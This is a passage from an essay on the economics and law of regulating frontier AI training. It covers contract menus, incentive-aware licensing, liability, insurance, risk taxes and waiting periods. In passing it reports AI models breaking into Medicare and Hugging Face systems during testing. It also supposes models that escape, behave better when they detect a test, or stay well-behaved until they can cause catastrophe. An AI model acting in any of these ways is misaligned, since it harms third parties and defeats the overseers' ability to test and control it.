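- The regulator knows the two slopes, even though it doesn't know the level of the firm's costs. For AI nobody has estimated either slope with any confidence. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models a charge on AI capacity in an economy with two sectors, illustrates the danger. Charging the wrong sector holds back the investment that would have reduced risk, and choosing separate rates for the two would take precise empirical calibration.
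- The price or limit stays in force for some time. A regulator that could revise it continually, with firms adjusting at once, would have no reason to prefer one to the other.
- The firm responds to a price by maximising profit. A developer that cares more about being first than about this year's accounts might pay the charge and carry on.
- The choice is between one price and one quantity. Weitzman conceded that there was no deep reason to consider only these two, and chose them because they are simple and familiar.

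The most important assumption is that the regulator can measure the quantity. It cannot pay for units of safety work, or charge for missing ones, unless it can count them. To enforce a limit, it only has to tell whether the firm has met it. In a footnote, Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Nobody can record how much of the pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a certain anti-pollution technology. A price is at a disadvantage, whatever the slopes, when a pass-or-fail check is easy and continuous measurement is hard.

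AI training often resembles the mine. An inspector could probably establish whether a run has live internet access, but nobody can directly measure how much risk the run creates per hour for other people's computers. So even if marginal harm were flat and the formula favoured a price, the regulator might have nothing suitable to price.

### Menus of contracts

When a regulator doesn't know a firm's costs, the firm would overstate them if asked. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best policy for such a regulator. The price a monopolist may charge and the subsidy it receives depend on the cost it reports, on terms that make an honest report earn it at least as much as a false one. In effect, the regulator offers a menu of prices and subsidies, and the firm chooses from it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later analysed a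 regulator that can see the firm's final costs but not how much the firm spent on reducing them. Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, fit both cases into one framework and find much the same pattern in each.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator buys safety work from a developer, and *q* units bring the public a benefit of 10*q* − *q*²/2, in millions of dollars. The developer's cost is either $1 million or $2 million per unit, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The regulator wants to maximize the benefit minus the payment, and the developer will refuse any contract that loses money.

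| Regulator's method | Contracts | Net benefit at unit cost 1 | Net benefit at unit cost 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform order | 8 units for 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Best menu | 9 units for 16, or 7 units for 14 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Regulator knows the cost | 9 units for 9, or 8 units for 16 | 40.5 | 32 | 36.25 |

With a uniform order, the regulator has to pay enough for a high-cost developer to accept, so a low-cost developer makes a profit of 8. The menu does a little better. A high-cost developer would break even on 7 units for 14 and lose 2 on 9 units for 16, so it takes the smaller contract. A low-cost developer makes 7 from either contract, so an extra dollar for the larger one would make it choose that. Its profit of 7 is an information rent, which it earns only because the regulator doesn't know its costs.

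The menu sets 7 units for a high-cost developer, although 8 would be ideal, because every unit in that contract makes it more tempting for a low-cost developer to pose as a high-cost one. If the regulator bought 8 units for 16, it would have to offer 17 for the larger contract. Dropping the eighth unit loses the regulator 0.5 when costs are high and saves it 1 when they are low. Armstrong and Sappington find the same pattern in the standard case generally. The efficient firm works at the ideal level and earns a rent, while the inefficient firm works below the ideal level and earns none.

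In this example, clever design adds $0.5 million to what the uniform order achieves, and knowing the developer's true cost adds a further $3.75 million. An audit that revealed that cost would be worth paying for at any price below $3.75 million. A regulator should therefore seek the facts first, and how far audits can supply them depends on access to developers.

The size of that gap depends on a value judgement about how much the developer's profit should count. The example gives it no weight, and most of the 3.75 is rent, which the public loses but the developer gains. A regulator that valued both sides' gains equally would offer 9 units for 17 or 8 units for 16. The combined gain to the public and the developer would then average 36.25, the same as if the regulator had known the cost, so an audit would add nothing. Few people would want a safety regulator to give a frontier developer's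 profits full weight, but giving them no weight is also extreme.

The result also depends on what the firm knows. Suppose the low-cost developer has a low unit cost because it spent 8.5 on automated testing tools. The regulator can now offer 9 units for 17.5 or 8 units for 16. Each developer breaks even on the contract meant for it and would lose 0.5 on the other, so the regulator gets the ideal amount of work without paying any rent. Armstrong and Sappington describe several such reversals. In one, the firm knows more about demand and its marginal cost falls as it expands, and the regulator does best to set a single price without trying to use the firm's knowledge. A regulator therefore has to understand what kind of private information the firm has before it can design a good menu.

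These menus rely on payments to the firm, and few governments are likely to pay frontier developers for each unit of safety. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem without such payments and found that, under certain conditions, the best policy is just a cap on the firm's price. An AI regulator could still offer other rewards, such as faster approval or protection from some lawsuits, but these are harder to set than payments because the regulator would have to guess what each is worth to a developer, and the developer knows this better.

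### Menus for AI developers

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this reasoning to AI in a newspaper column, *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He argues that regulators cannot see a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that developers know this and act strategically, so uniform rules can do harm. He says that some companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that gave more meritocratic results than human judgement alone, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. This is one economist's report about his own clients, and it concerns hiring software, which is very different from frontier training.

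His remedy is to let firms choose among regulatory tracks. In one version, a firm can open itself completely to a certified auditor in return for light rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes whether or not it was careless. A safe firm has little to fear from the auditor, while a risky firm should prefer liability to being caught. The regulator could then infer from a firm's choice which kind it is.

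In an invented example, a safe developer expects to cause $5 million of harm and a risky one $20 million, and opening up to an auditor costs either of them $3 million. The safe developer chooses the audit because $3 million is less than $5 million. The risky one will choose it too, and pass itself off as safe, unless the expected penalty for being caught is more than $17 million. The fine therefore has to exceed $34 million if the auditor catches it half the time, or $170 million if the auditor catches it one time in ten.

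So the menu can sort developers only as well as the auditor can, and the regulator still has to find out what happens inside a company. The other track depends on the firm being able to pay for the harm, which is a problem for liability in general. Unlike Baron and Myerson's monopolist, a frontier developer may also sincerely believe that it is safe and be wrong, and no menu can reveal what the firm itself doesn't know.

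*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also suggests, as a direction for research, applying Laffont and Tirole's incentive theory to the licensing of AI agents.

### When test results can decide who enters the market

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea much further. It assumes that a provider knows how its model performs, while the regulator can only run the model on test cases. Because the number of tests is finite, a bad model may do well by chance. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which sets the most it may earn for each possible test result. The regulator aims to design the licences so that no provider with a non-compliant model can expect to recover the fee, while every provider with a compliant model can find at least one profitable licence. Providers with non-compliant models then choose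 not to enter. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which is sensible because it knows more.

The main theorem is that such licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex. Mathematicians who study imprecise probabilities call such a set a credal set. Convexity means that if two models break the rule, a model that switches between them at random also breaks it.

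Ordinary rules violate this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60% on both an honesty test and a security test. One model scores 90% on honesty and 40% on security, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random will score 65% on both tests and pass, without improving either model.

Whatever licence the regulator offers, it must either let in a model that fails the rule or shut out a mixture that meets the rule as written. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of what the two models would earn on the same licence. If the entry fee is $15 million and neither model's expected earnings exceed that, the mixture's don't either. The same problem can arise whenever a provider has to pass every item on a list, and Singh and colleagues point out that regulators often write such rules.

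They suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator can treat all mixtures of failing models as failing, which keeps out every bad model but also some good ones. Or it can replace the list with a single average, for which suitable licences exist. The second option is unattractive for dangerous capabilities because a high average can hide a serious weakness. If the rule required an average of at least 60%, both of the original models would pass with 65%, despite a glaring weakness in each. For frontier models, the stricter option seems better, though it would turn away some developers that have done nothing wrong.

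The experiments were small. In one, Singh and colleagues used an image classifier that separates land birds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The regulator wanted to keep out models that used this shortcut. Over repeated tests, the licence of a model trained to avoid it rose to the maximum of 250, while the ordinary model never earned back its fee of 15. In a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, a regulator that checked for each pattern separately gave a licence to a provider that mixed all three, but a regulator that also counted mixtures as forbidden did not.

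The theorem is about entry to a market, so it applies to the release of a frontier model but doesn't cover harm during a training run. It assumes that providers know how their models perform and act rationally on expected profit, and that the evidence reflects how the model behaves in use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would break that last assumption. Tests can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has only about a 0.3% chance of turning up in 300 tests. For now, a regulator would probably benefit most from using the paper to check whether its own rules let a developer pass by combining two models that each fail.

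### Sulphur dioxide and the need for a meter

The best-known practical success of this kind of economics is the American trading of allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Weitzman had used the gas as an example in 1974, noting that the case for a price is stronger with several types of polluter than with one large source. He also discussed a proposal by the economist J. H. Dales to fix total pollution and let firms trade the right to emit it. The United States adopted a scheme of this sort for power stations in 1990. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and it could buy allowances from other plants or sell its spare ones.

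Trading saves money because some plants can cut emissions at lower cost than others. Suppose emissions must fall by 100 tons, and one plant can cut them for $200 a ton while another has to pay $600. If a uniform standard makes each plant cut 50 tons, the total cost is $40,000. If the first plant makes the whole cut and sells its spare allowances to the second, the total cost is $20,000. The regulator doesn't have to know which plant has lower costs, because the owners find out by trading. Trading uses local knowledge as Hayek described, within a limit that lawmakers set.

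Economists have generally concluded that the programme cost less than uniform standards would have. The size of the saving is harder to estimate, because nobody observed what the plants would have done under uniform standards, and cheap low-sulphur coal from the western states was bringing costs down anyway.

The scheme relied on monitors in the smokestacks that measured emissions continuously. Without them, a plant could have sold allowances for cuts it never made. The regulator needed to know only the plants' emissions, and could leave other details, such as the price of coal and the condition of the boilers, to the people who ran the plants.

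Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring the danger of a training run. Economic models tend to assume that safety can be measured. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, treats safety as an abstract quantity, while acknowledging that deployment requires metrics and test methods for measuring risk. Today, a regulator could meter only the inputs to a training run.

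Electricity use is the easiest thing for a regulator to measure. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already record how much power and water a data centre uses, but that it is much harder to tell how much of this is for AI. They ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts, since its results indirectly produce training data. A tax on electricity might also lead companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes. Even a perfect measure of electricity use would not show the risk of most of the harms that worry safety researchers, because a securely isolated training run and a reckless one can use the same amount of power.

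Computation comes closer to being a workable basis for regulation. Developers must track it for their own budgets, and the most capable models have generally needed a lot of it. A law could therefore attach duties to training runs above a certain size, known as a compute threshold. But the danger per unit of computation varies enormously with what the developer does, and a charge on computation would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one.

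Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, analysed a similar problem in general terms. His regulator knows the average harm or benefit from each unit of an activity, but not how that harm or benefit varies with people's eagerness to take part. To get the best result in the worst case, the regulator should set a ceiling on a harmful activity or a floor under a beneficial one, even if it could use any schedule of prices. His main example is vaccination. A subsidy mostly attracts people who are keen to be vaccinated. It achieves little if they were already taking precautions and the others are the ones who spread the disease, but it works well if the keenest people are also the most likely to spread it. By the same reasoning, a tax on computation would work badly if the developers most willing to pay it were also the most dangerous. Nobody has established whether they are.

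Letting developers trade hours of live internet access for their models could easily make things worse. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant can roughly substitute for a ton from another, but an hour of access for a weak model is not equivalent to an hour for a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities.

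Internet access is probably easier to meter than most features of training, because the developer can route a model's traffic through a gateway and log every connection. But a count of connections would not distinguish a visit to a weather page from an attempt to break into a hospital's server, so the regulator would need somebody to read the log and judge what the model was doing. OpenAI had records of the Medicare break-in but apparently did not notice it for weeks.

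## Can liability, insurance and taxes make developers train safely?

The prospect of paying for damage should make developers careful before any occurs. Courts can often measure damage after it happens, although nobody can measure the danger of a training run. If liability is too weak a deterrent, lawmakers can also require insurance, tax risk or reward safety work, but these measures depend on someone judging the risk in advance.

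### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability makes a developer pay for any harm it causes, whereas negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than a court requires. Steven Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that either rule can produce the right amount of care. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *h* the harm, the ideal amount of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A strictly liable developer bears both costs and so chooses this amount. Under negligence, a developer also chooses it if the court requires it, because spending less would make the developer liable for *h* and spending more would gain it nothing.

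A court needs to know less under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, it has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also work out the ideal level of care and find out what the developer did. For a training run with live internet access, that means deciding how well the developer should have sealed the sandbox, which is much of what an expert with a veto would have to decide. Only strict liability rewards precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and the equivalent in training might be how attentively an engineer reads the logs.

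Negligence also allows too much of a risky activity. Suppose due care costs $0.5 million per internet run and still leaves $3 million of expected harm. The first run is worth $10 million to the developer, and each further run is worth $1 million less. Under strict liability each run costs the developer $3.5 million, so it stops after seven. Under negligence a developer that takes due care pays only the $0.5 million per run, so it does ten. The three extra runs are worth $6 million but cost society $10.5 million in care and expected harm.

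Strict liability does worse when several independent parties contribute to one accident, such as the developer of an AI agent and a company that runs it. If a court splits the damages evenly between the two, each gains only half of what its own precautions save. Under negligence, a careless party pays all the damages if the other was careful.

American courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants them to treat frontier AI as one of those activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out his comparison with keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. He notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that state legislatures could make the change if judges won't.

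Courts have had little chance to decide what due care means in frontier training. The best-known American lawsuit over harm from a chatbot concerned a consumer product. Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.ai's chatbot, died by suicide. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Because the case settled, other developers have no ruling on how much care the court would have required.

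### Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had, on the whole, chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious dangers to health and the environment.

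A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses most of this mathematically. In the model, each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range of possibilities, so it has to set the same standard of care for everyone. Liability lets parties use what they know, but they take too little care if they might not be sued or could not pay in full.

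An invented example with two developers shows how the comparison can go either way. An accident would cause $4 million of harm at one and $196 million at the other, and spending *x* million dollars on precautions reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). Ideally the safer developer would spend $1 million and the more dangerous one $13 million. Precautions and expected harm would then cost $30 million in total. If a regulator cannot tell the developers apart, its best option is to require $9 million from each, and the total rises to $38 million.

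| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Uniform standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $30 million | $38 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 4 | $38 million | $38 million | $37 million |
| 1 in 16 | $62.5 million | $38 million | $38 million |

When the chance of a lawsuit is 1 in 4, the best combination of liability and regulation includes a required minimum of only $1 million. The more dangerous developer already spends $6 million because it fears being sued, so the regulator can set the minimum to suit the safer one. Shavell finds more generally that using both methods is best unless liability works perfectly or hardly at all. When both are used, the required standard can usually be lower than under regulation alone.

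The main reason to rely on liability is that a frontier developer knows more than a regulator about its own training runs. But it probably knows less than a government about weak points in hospitals or power grids. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator has information about risk that the parties lack. If the parties underestimate the danger, they take too little care under liability, and a regulatory standard can correct this.

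Developers may well escape lawsuits for harm that is hard to notice or trace. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in for weeks. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that divide a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Disclosure rules that require logs and incident reports would make liability more effective by helping victims to sue.

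Some harm has no suitable defendant to hold liable. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil considers a laboratory that sets off a race in which laboratories move faster and take less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make that laboratory pay for harm its rivals then caused.

Administrative cost matters less for frontier AI than in most industries. Courts have a great advantage over inspectors when millions of drivers each pose a small risk, but there are only five to ten frontier developers. Even an agency of 500 specialists, each costing $1 million per year, would spend $500 million a year, which is little compared with the harm that people fear. The remaining question is whether the developer can pay for the harm it causes, and that depends almost entirely on how bad the accident is.

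### When the harm is larger than the firm

Lawyers call defendants judgment proof if they cannot pay what a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that firms can be judgment proof too. Frontier developers could easily pay for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not for a catastrophe.

Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected cost of $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so avoiding the risk is worth $1 billion to it. If a precaution costing $2 billion would remove the risk, the world would gain $8 billion, but the developer would be $1 billion worse off. The developer also has no financial reason to keep a $10 trillion disaster from becoming a $20 trillion one.

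A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because it rests on hopes of future profit, which a catastrophe would destroy. Suppliers would compete with victims for whatever remained. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, most of it impossible to cancel. These figures come from Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that cites press reports. If victims could collect only $200 billion from the developer in the example, avoiding the risk would be worth only $0.2 billion to it. But the people who run the company would suffer the catastrophe too, and they presumably care about more than the company's finances.

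Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose a precaution costs $0.8 billion and halves the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, it saves the $1 trillion developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer won't buy it. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as due care, it removes the entire $1 billion of expected liability and is worth buying. But this works only if the court can specify the right precaution, and no liability rule would make the same developer spend $2 billion, which is more than its expected liability.

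Shavell lists several remedies. One is to exclude firms with too few assets from the activity, but no developer has $10 trillion, so requiring enough to cover the full harm would amount to a ban. Another is to make a parent company or lender liable as well, which adds assets and gives whoever controls the money a reason to check what the developer is doing. A third is criminal liability, which Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* recommends for the heads of AI companies. The threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's wealth, but prosecutors usually have to prove personal fault, which would be hard if nobody inside the company was watching when the accident happened.

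### Taxes on risk

A developer that could not pay for the harm it might cause can still pay a tax equal to the expected harm, because that is much smaller. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The firm could not pay the damages, but it could pay a tax of $10,000. Similarly, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay a tax of $10 billion for the training run in the earlier example.

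To set the tax correctly, someone has to know the chance of an accident. If it is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the tax should be $1 billion, and there is no record of past accidents to show which figure is right. A court applying ordinary liability doesn't need to know the chance, because it acts after the accident.

The tax must also fall when the developer takes more care. If the government charges $10 billion regardless of the precautions, the developer can avoid the tax only by cancelling the run and has no reason to spend money on making it safer. The tax office would therefore have to judge how much each precaution reduces the risk, which is the same judgement that makes direct control difficult.

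### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen, because he assumes that most of the expected harm lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. He wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that resemble those scenarios. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that developers should then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

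In the running example, the developer expects to bear only $1 billion of a $10 billion risk, a shortfall of $9 billion. Suppose the same run has a 5% chance of a near miss, in which the model escapes and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. A court could make up the shortfall by charging $180 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, because 5% of $180 billion is $9 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay that. If near misses were rarer, the award would have to be larger, and at a chance below 0.9% it would exceed the developer's entire value. The method therefore works here only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

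An award of that size would be 1,800 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The court would also need to estimate the same 0.1% figure that the tax requires, but it would at least have evidence from a real incident, and safety researchers could testify about what might have happened next. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to enforce AI liability consistently. The Institute for Law & AI replied that he overlooks the limits of federal regulation.

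Developers might also respond by preventing near misses without making catastrophe less likely. They could block the kind of escape that leads to lawsuits but leave the model as prone to escape as before. Weil conceded this in a discussion of his proposal. He therefore wants the formula to depend heavily on elasticity, meaning how much the catastrophic risk falls when developers reduce the smaller harm. The award should be large if halving the number of escapes would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and small if it would hardly affect that chance. Nobody has measured these elasticities for frontier models.

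The proposal cannot work if a catastrophe comes without warning, as Weil also accepts. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses for which a court could punish its developer.

### Required insurance

Insurance can make a developer bear more of the risk than its own assets allow. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

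Taking care lowers a customer's premium only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and the insurer pays for the accident, so required insurance can make people less careful than they would have been without it. An insurer of training runs would need to know how a developer isolates its models, who watches them and how quickly staff respond to alarms.

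An insurer would also have to price a harm that has never happened. If 1,000 comparable runs have passed without a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule implies only that the chance per run is probably below about 0.3%. For a $100 billion policy, a fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $300 million per run. Even this range assumes that the runs are comparable, whereas each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. The insurer would have to rely on expert judgement, as a regulator would, though it would have its own money at stake and could require inspections in the contract.

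An insurer can go bankrupt too. The combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, was below $1 trillion in 2025, so nobody could honour a $10 trillion policy. An insurer also has no more reason than the developer to worry about losses beyond its own capital. Weil's framework, as summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow and use punitive damages for what insurers cannot cover.

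Existing AI insurance covers much smaller risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from malfunctioning chatbots and similar tools. Other insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that hesitate to cover ordinary business uses are unlikely to offer large policies on frontier training soon unless a law creates the market.

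The United States created such a market for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers were willing to cover only about $60 million per reactor, far less than a bad accident might cost. Congress required operators to buy this cover, promised up to $500 million of government money on top, and capped liability at the total. It later replaced the government's share with a pool that all reactor owners pay into only after an accident. Each site now carries roughly $500 million of private insurance, and if damage exceeded that, the owners would pay up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to around $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

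A similar arrangement would give each frontier developer a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. But $16 billion is less than 0.2% of $10 trillion. Eight developers would each have to pledge $1.25 trillion to cover the $10 trillion, which few if any could pay. A cap on liability also removes the financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. The nuclear industry's safety record is weak evidence of how insurance would work alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor.

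### Rewards for safety work

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues for rewarding developers instead of threatening them. The rewards include tax credits for safety research, discounts for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and prizes. Arbel thinks they are more likely than mandates to win approval in Washington, and that they could improve safety techniques that later laws might require.

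In theory, rewards work even if the developer could never pay for the harm, an advantage that Arbel does not discuss. In the earlier example, a precaution costs $2 billion and is worth only $1 billion to the developer. A tax credit for 60% of the cost would reduce the developer's share to $0.8 billion and make the precaution worth buying.

The tax authority then has to identify which work counts as safety work. Arbel calls this the most serious objection, and notes that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general capability, even if nobody worked on safety. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities and would be foolish to run elaborate schemes for modest subsidies. But a developer could simply claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. A 20% credit on $1 billion of such work would cost the public $200 million without producing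 any additional safety work. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal propose audits to limit abuse, but these again depend on access to the company.

Arbel's main model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave tax credits for research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit affected which research they spent more on. Arbel thinks a credit could do the same for AI safety. He says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and left it with 1% to 2%. Drug companies and AI developers have comparable motives, but officials can tell fairly easily whether a drug trial concerns a rare disease, and they would find it harder to tell whether an experiment on reward design was meant to make a model honest or merely more useful.

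The evidence that prestige encourages safety is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an American workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But employers need a good safety record to join, so the gap may exist only because safe employers applied. He also notes that Volvo gave away its design for the three-point seat belt in 1959 and became famous for safety. But seat belts protect the people who buy the car, and customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers from a training run.

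### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions entered American politics in September 2026, after Amodei called on developers to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline the two companies (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A few days later he said that developers would be held liable if problems arose and that new regulation was unnecessary (Mint, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*).

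Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that holding developers responsible for their own models would do more for safety than anything else. He urged Congress not to grant the liability exemption he said the laboratories wanted. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* shows that this account of the laboratories' position was only partly fair. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. A week later, Bessent was still refusing to make government a "liability shield", as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

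Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, also sees little need for new rules. He said that existing cyber laws probably suffice if the authorities enforce them and adapt them to AI. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) presents this as an argument against a new bureaucracy. But Delangue also said that penalties should reflect the risk an attack poses to society as well as the damage it does. Taken literally, that goes well beyond compensation and is close to Weil's punitive damages.

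Amodei answered in a second essay, which Zvi quotes at length. He would keep existing liability even for companies that comply with an AI law, but he doesn't think liability is enough. He wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". This is close to Shavell's conclusion about harms that firms cannot fully pay for. But the liability Amodei has in mind depends on fault, so a developer that took reasonable care would not pay for accidents that happened anyway. Weil's strict liability would be considerably harsher on Anthropic.

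Legal scholars disagree more about how central liability should be. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. There is also a respectable argument against Amodei's refusal to let compliance protect a company from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity along with harmful activity. They would let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

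Much of the public dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI's threat to humanity are overblown. If he is right, most harm will be small enough for developers to pay for, and liability can give them most of the incentive they need to train safely, as long as victims can trace the harm. If there is even a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, liability leaves most of the risk with the public. His advice to developers, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", assumes that they will stop when they should, but they have too little money at stake to be relied on to do so.

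Product liability may also miss harm during training. The EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, but its rules compensate individuals for harm from defective products that companies have put on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and their victim was a company. A company harmed this way in Europe would have to rely on other laws and might have to prove the developer was at fault.

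## What would direct control of training decisions require?

A tax or an insurance premium on risky training works only if somebody can judge the risk in advance. A government could instead let that person make the training decisions. How much they would need to know depends heavily on the form of control. The table orders five forms from the least demanding to the most.

| Form of control | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal |
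|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The legislature, once | The date training ended, and how new the model's abilities are | A fixed time, such as 60 days | The wait ends before anyone finds the danger | A harmless model sits idle |
| Compute or capability threshold | Whoever sets the line | Computation used, or a test score | At once | A dangerous model stays below the line | A harmless model above it stops or bears extra duties |
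| Safety case | An expert reviewer | The developer's argument and test results | Weeks | The run does harm with official approval | The run starts late or never |
| Licence with power to stop a run | An agency | All of this, plus live information from the run | Minutes to days for a stop | The same, and others may relax because an agency is watching | Idle chips and a lost lead |
| Publicly run project | Officials who manage the run | Everything a developer would know | As fast as a company's managers | Harm with no independent regulator | No competitor to try the rejected idea |

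The speeds in the last three rows are estimates, because these forms exist only on paper for frontier training.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period requires little of officials because it ends on a fixed date. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for a federal law, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own, more capable successors. Under his plan, developers could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An inspector would mainly need to know when training ended and which models the research staff used afterwards, and a developer's logs should record both.

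Defining the terms is harder. A developer could split one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Reinforcement learning can go on for months, so staff could use an unfinished version of the model before the timed period begins. Anthropic's own trial exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared the model for internal use, but some experiments serve both safety and capability.

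That trial lasts only 14 days per model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it, but Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he sees as an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days to that period, even if all research stopped during each one.

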